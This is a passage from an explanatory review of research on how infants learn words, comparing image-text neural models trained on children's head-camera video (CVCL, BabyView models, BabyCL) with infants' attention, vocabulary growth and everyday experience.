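| Classifier trained on labelled frames | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The most useful comparison is with the shuffled version, which was trained on the same frames and utterances as CVCL, but with each utterance paired with a randomly chosen frame. It scored close to chance, so CVCL must have learned the words from what was in view when the child heard them.

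CVCL scored close to CLIP on the child's own frames, although CLIP had trained on 400 million pairs. The similar scores do not show that CVCL learned the words nearly as well, because ambiguous categories such as "floor" and "hand" lowered CLIP's score. CLIP did well on the new images, which showed one object each, while CVCL scored above 50% in only 16 of the 64 categories. CVCL also had few training examples for some of the words. "Crib", "desk" and "pizza" appeared just three times each in its data, while "ball" appeared 481 times.

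One of CVCL's mistakes shows a limit of learning from co-occurrence. The child's parents mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the model linked "hand" to images of sand. The ratio described above would lead to the same error, because it measures which images accompany a word, not what the speaker means.

Vong and colleagues concluded that learning visual features and tracking associations across situations are enough to acquire word-referent mappings from one child's experience. They did not rule out that children also use social cues, grammar or mutual exclusivity.

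Linda Smith called the work "a real contribution" and "an elegant demonstration" in Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*. But she said that it was not sufficient evidence of what happens when a child learns language, and that factors beyond simple pattern recognition probably also play a part. Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist at the Australian National University, similarly described the results as "existence proofs" of one way in which children might learn, in Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024). Jessica Sullivan, who helped create SAYCam, told Scientific American that she had once thought nobody could learn a word's meaning without specific machinery built into the mind, and that the study had changed her view.

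### All three children

CVCL was trained on recordings from a single child and tested on frames from the same videos. Vong and Lake addressed both problems in a follow-up released in 2025 and published in expanded form in 2026. They used speech-recognition software to transcribe about 500 hours of SAYCam video, which gave them about seven times as many utterances as before.

They first trained models on recordings of the original child, whom they call S. A model trained on automatic transcripts of the original videos scored 56.9% on the 22-category test. Another, trained only on other videos of S, scored 57.1%, so CVCL's success did not depend on having seen the test videos. Training on all of S's recordings, about 3.5 times as much data as CVCL had, raised the score only to 63.2%.

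Vong and Lake then trained separate models on each child's recordings. They tested the models on 41 categories using frames from that child's videos, and on 60 categories using new images. They used CLIP to measure referential alignment, the degree to which an utterance refers to something in view, by counting the training pairs in which the frame and utterance matched well.

| Child | Hours of video | Well-matched training pairs | Child's own frames, 41 categories | New images, 60 categories |
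|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 221 | 9,320 (7.6%) | 51% | 36–37% |
| Y | 137 | 3,514 (4.9%) | 49% | 28% |
| A | 141 | 3,223 (4.4%) | 43% | 30% |

All three scores on the children's own frames are well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the original result was not limited to S. The models also scored above chance on frames from the other two children, though lower than on frames from the child they had trained on. More complex text encoders made little difference.

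Vong and Lake attribute the differences between children mainly to the number of well-matched pairs. In A's videos, the parents often talked to each other about things the camera did not show. This probably makes words harder to learn, but the figures fit the explanation only loosely. S had more than two and a half times as many well-matched pairs as Y, yet the model trained on S's videos scored only two points higher on the child's own frames. Y had only slightly more pairs than A, yet Y's model scored six points higher than A's on that test, and A's model did better on new images. The test frames also differed from child to child, and some of S's came from videos used in training. With only three children, one of whom had far more video than the others, the study cannot separate the effect of alignment from the effect of the amount of data.

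## How far does the comparison between infants and these models hold?

### Recognising objects

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined how far a model's success depends on the amount of video, on how well the speech matches it, and on how well the model recognises objects. Recordings from three children could not show this, so they used a much larger collection called BabyView. Their 2,441 hours of head-camera video from 48 children gave them about 1.7 million utterances, each paired with a frame. That is about 45 times as many as CVCL had.

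Frank and colleagues used contrastive training only to link words to images. Their models' image encoders had already been trained, without labels or captions, and stayed fixed. Some encoders had trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet, and others only on frames from the children's videos. The researchers then gave the models a four-way test with photographs of 60 common objects.

The best model with an internet-trained encoder scored 81.6%. Models with encoders trained on the children's video beat chance given enough data, but scored far lower at every amount, consistent with Vong and Lake's earlier results.

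The test photographs look like internet images, which might have given the internet-trained encoders an unfair advantage. Frank and colleagues therefore made another test from the children's own video, with 82 categories, and the internet-trained encoders still did clearly better. The other encoders could sort the original test photographs into categories almost perfectly when no words were involved. Their difficulty seems to arise earlier, when the model has to connect a word with one object in a cluttered frame of a living room.

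Models trained on data from one child or a few did about as well as models trained on the same amount of data from many children.

The 81.6% therefore shows what a learner can get from children's everyday experience if it can already recognise objects well. Infants also become good at recognising objects, but without seeing 1.7 billion photographs. Frank and colleagues leave open whether infants learn this ability from experience or partly inherit it.

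### How often speech matches what the child sees

Frank and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial AI model, to rate how strongly each utterance referred to an object visible in its frame. It rated about 10% of the utterance-frame pairs as aligned. Training the best model on these pairs alone raised its score from 81.6% to 88.8%. Removing them from the full set reduced accuracy sharply, while removing an equal number of comparable unaligned pairs improved it slightly.

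The true share of aligned pairs may be higher. Two people checked 1,500 of the ratings, and their judgements suggest it is about 16%.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, had already estimated the share by another method, using 325 hours of speech from 19 BabyView families. They used CLIP to compare each utterance with the frames recorded during it, and kept the highest score. On average, 12.64% of adults' utterances closely matched what the child could see. The figure was about 8% in some families and 16% in others.

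To check the scores, Tan and colleagues asked 80 adults to match frames with utterances from four choices. The adults did better on pairs with higher CLIP scores, but they matched some pairs that CLIP had scored low. CLIP also sometimes gave a high score to a scene that suited the words but lacked the object, as when a parent offered to fetch a fork and the frame showed a kitchen with no fork. The two estimates are not independent, since both come from BabyView. Vong and Lake's figures for the three SAYCam children were lower.

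All these figures point to a large difference between infants and a model like CLIP. People usually write captions to go with a picture, whereas parents also talk to each other, make plans and mention things in the next room. Gemini could pick out the useful utterances only because it already knew the words, so an infant can't select them the same way. Infants might instead use a parent's gaze or gestures. Frank and colleagues point to studies in which toddlers who were more sensitive to such cues learned words faster, and suggest building models that select for themselves which utterances to learn from.

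### The course of learning

Frank and colleagues assumed that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, so their recordings amount to about 0.6 of a year of waking time. They compared the models with children on 40 words from the four-way test, using parents' reports of which words their children knew. They assumed that a child would answer correctly for a known word and guess otherwise, so a child who knew half the words would score 62.5%.

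The models began learning from small amounts of data and improved gradually. One-year-olds know few of the words, although they have already had more hours of experience than the recordings contain. During their second year they improve far more steeply than the models. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48%, partly because some of the words were missing from its training data. The children's scores on this test also rose much more steeply than the models' scores.

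The comparison is loose. Each point on the models' curve comes from models trained separately on a certain amount of randomly chosen data, which they went through 20 times, so the curve does not follow one learner over time. Parents' reports may also miss words that an infant partly knows, since laboratory studies have found traces of word knowledge at six to nine months. Still, only a very large error could account for the difference between the children's late, steep rise and the models' early, gradual one.

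Frank and colleagues can only speculate about the cause. It may be that children's memory and attention mature, or that they get better at recognising objects, forming concepts and working out what other people mean. Part of the change may also be that adults can more easily see what a child knows. The memory explanation fits Vlach and Johnson's results with spaced showings. Better object recognition also seems plausible as a cause, because the best model started with an image encoder that was already trained, while infants are still learning to recognise things when they hear their first words. But nobody has shown how much any of these changes contributes.

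### Repetition and order

CVCL was trained on the same data up to 400 times in shuffled order, whereas a child experiences each day once. In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, Jeffrey Bowers (2025) argues that because networks and children learn in such different conditions, the networks' success cannot settle whether children have innate knowledge of language. He adds that children who hear only a degraded language can create a well-structured new one, that humans but not networks have a critical period for learning language, and that networks learn impossible languages about as easily as possible ones. Those three points concern language as a whole more than the names of objects, so the difference in training is the more direct objection for CVCL.

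In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a model called BabyCL to answer the objection about repeated training. Their co-author Brenden Lake also helped build CVCL. BabyCL receives the recordings of the child S once, in the order they were made. It divides the video into events of about three minutes and stores some of the past material to mix into later training steps, a method called replay. Besides matching frames with utterances, BabyCL learns to match altered copies of the same frame and to identify which event a frame came from.

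Jiang and colleagues compared four kinds of training on the four-way test with frames from the child's own videos:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| CVCL, shuffled data, 400 passes | 57.3% |
| CVCL, one pass in order | 27.5% |
| CVCL, one pass in order with replay | 36.4% |
| BabyCL, one pass in order with replay | 43.4% |

With its usual training method, CVCL learned almost nothing from one ordered pass, scoring 27.5%, which is close to chance. Replay raised the score, and BabyCL's other changes raised it further with the same number of adjustments to the network. So a network can learn some words without hundreds of shuffled passes, but BabyCL still scored 14 points lower than CVCL did with them.

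BabyCL also relies on a large memory. It receives new video only once but can return to it many times, and its stores can hold the equivalent of 60% of the stream. When Jiang and colleagues cut the video store to 12%, BabyCL's best score fell from 45.0% to 38.5%, only a point above the version of CVCL with replay. Infants may well remember earlier scenes, but they probably don't keep exact copies of more than half of them. BabyCL therefore only partly addresses the criticism of repeated, shuffled training, and it does not test Bowers's wider claim about innate knowledge.

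Ordered experience may even be an advantage. In the Santa Fe Institute podcast episode *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 4* (2024), Linda Smith described networks that had first trained on head-camera images in the order in which infants see them, from birth to 12 months. These networks were later better at learning names for objects and actions than networks that had received the images in reverse or random order. This is compatible with the BabyCL results, because Smith was describing how infants' views change over many months. A network that trains on video in order also receives long runs of nearly identical frames, and it tends to forget what came before them.

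### What infants choose to look at

Unlike a model trained on recordings, infants influence what they see by turning their heads, picking things up and looking at one thing rather than another. The studies of filmed scenes relied on adults' guesses. In *The infant's view redefines the problem of referential uncertainty*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead measured where infants looked when they heard a name. The 36 infants, aged about 19 months on average, wore eye trackers while they and their parents played with 24 toys. The parents, who did not know that the study was about words, named toys about 1,500 times.

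Yu and colleagues examined where infants looked in the three seconds after a parent began an utterance that named a toy. In about a third of cases, the infant looked at the named toy and at no other toy. In another third, the infant never looked at the named toy, and usually spent most of the time looking at one other toy. In the remaining third, the infant divided the time between the named toy and others. The pattern was much the same for familiar and unfamiliar names. Infants also concentrated on one toy when the parent was silent or talking about something else, so they were not simply responding to the name.

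When faced with Quine's problem, these infants usually took in one candidate at a time rather than choosing among 24 toys, and that candidate was about as likely to be entirely wrong as entirely right. They still had to combine evidence from several occasions, but from far fewer pairings than if they had considered everything in the room. Frank and colleagues tried something partly similar with their models by dividing each frame into 16 regions and using the one that best matched the utterance. This improved only some models, and only modestly. Unlike the infants, who were often already looking at one toy, the models used the words to choose the region. However, toy play in a laboratory is an unusually favourable setting, and Yu and colleagues do not know whether infants look in the same way during meals or while someone reads to them.

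Infants' choices also affect how useful their views are to a machine. In *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020), Tsutsui, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, including Chen Yu, compared the views of infants and parents in similar play sessions. They trained an image classifier on the three seconds of video after each time a toy was named, using the toy's name as the label and blurring the parts of each frame that the wearer wasn't looking at. They then tested it on clean photographs of the same 24 toys, so guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

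With 200 namings, the classifier scored 16% when trained on the infants' views and 8% when trained on the parents'. More data improved the score only for the infants' views. The infants' attention made an even larger difference. The classifier scored 39% when trained only on namings during which an infant looked steadily at the named toy, and 8% when trained on the same number of namings during which an infant looked steadily at another toy. Toys that filled more of the infant's view were also easier to learn, even when the infants' attention was similar.

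Tsutsui and colleagues conclude that infants' views contain enough information for a machine to learn the toys' names. But their classifier had already been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and they gave it only the toys' names rather than everything the parents said. Their comparison of infants' and parents' views is stronger evidence, because both versions of the classifier had these advantages and differed only in whose view they received.

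At home, names are much rarer than in the toy sessions. In *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, Clerkin and Smith (2022) analysed head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They chose 40 kinds of object whose names infants usually learn early. On average, an object of a given kind came into view at 45% of the meals, but someone said its name at only 7%. When someone said the name, the object appeared at some point during the same meal 74% of the time.

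Clerkin and Smith suggest that infants learn in two stages. Infants first see spoons at meal after meal and form a lasting memory of what spoons look like. When somebody later says "spoon", seeing one revives that memory, and the infant can attach the name after only a few hearings. Clerkin and Smith think the existing theories of cross-situational learning and hypothesis testing both have trouble explaining how infants learn names they rarely hear, but could accommodate this process if they included what infants already remember about objects.

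The recordings fit this account but don't test it, because Clerkin and Smith did not measure whether the infants learned the words. They also counted a name and an object as occurring together even if several minutes separated them. Bananas are harder to explain, because infants of this age recognise whole bananas by name in the laboratory, even though the bananas in the recordings were seldom in view and usually mashed or in pieces. Clerkin and Smith suggest that the memory of how a banana tastes, smells and feels might help, and image-text models have no such memories.

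This account makes infants more like the models in one respect, since the models' image encoders also did most or all of their learning before any words were introduced. Infants and models still differ in how well this first stage works and in how many examples they need in the second, when they learn words.

On the podcast, Smith said the main weakness of current AI is its data. "The data for training children has been curated by evolution," she said, whereas companies collect whatever is on the web. She also said children's actions depend on what they already know, so what they see next is related to what they need to learn. Michael Frank, who led the BabyView study, was more cautious in the same episode. He said models trained on children's videos did not improve very much with more data, because a child may see the same truck over and over and only one dog.

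Frank's later results with BabyView support his caution but do not rule out Smith's view. A recording shows what one child chose to look at, but a network trained on it cannot get new views of whatever it has failed to learn.

### What a model's success can show

CVCL learned some words from one child's recordings, which shows that the recordings contain enough information for one kind of network to do so. CVCL could not follow a parent's gaze and had no built-in rules about what words mean, so neither is needed to learn as much as it did. But what it learned carried over poorly to new images.

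Warstadt and Bowman (2022) argue in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* that such results are more relevant to humans when the model has no significant advantages over them. The 81.6% in the BabyView study is less informative by this standard because that model's encoder had trained on internet images. All the image-text models that trained on children's recordings also received speech as written words, whereas infants must find words in a stream of sound. Infants have advantages of their own, including touch, movement and people who respond to them.

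A failure is harder to interpret than a success. Models with encoders trained on children's video scored low, which shows that this kind of training did not work well, but another method might get more from the same video.

Even a model that learned the same words as an infant might learn them by a different process, so similar results can reveal little about how each one learns. In the BabyView study, Frank and colleagues compared how close the best model placed pairs of nouns with how closely related adults judged them to be, and found a correlation of up to 0.31. A model that learned only from the transcripts, without any images, reached 0.45, but this doesn't show that people learn nouns without seeing anything. Frank and colleagues think that any similarity between their models and human learners probably comes from the structure of the problem, not from a shared way of solving it.

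Only cases in which different ways of learning lead to different results can provide evidence about the learning process. Vong and Lake's 2022 tests of mutual exclusivity were such cases, but the people they compared their networks with were not one-year-olds, so the networks' failures do not show how the infants in Smith and Yu's experiment learned.
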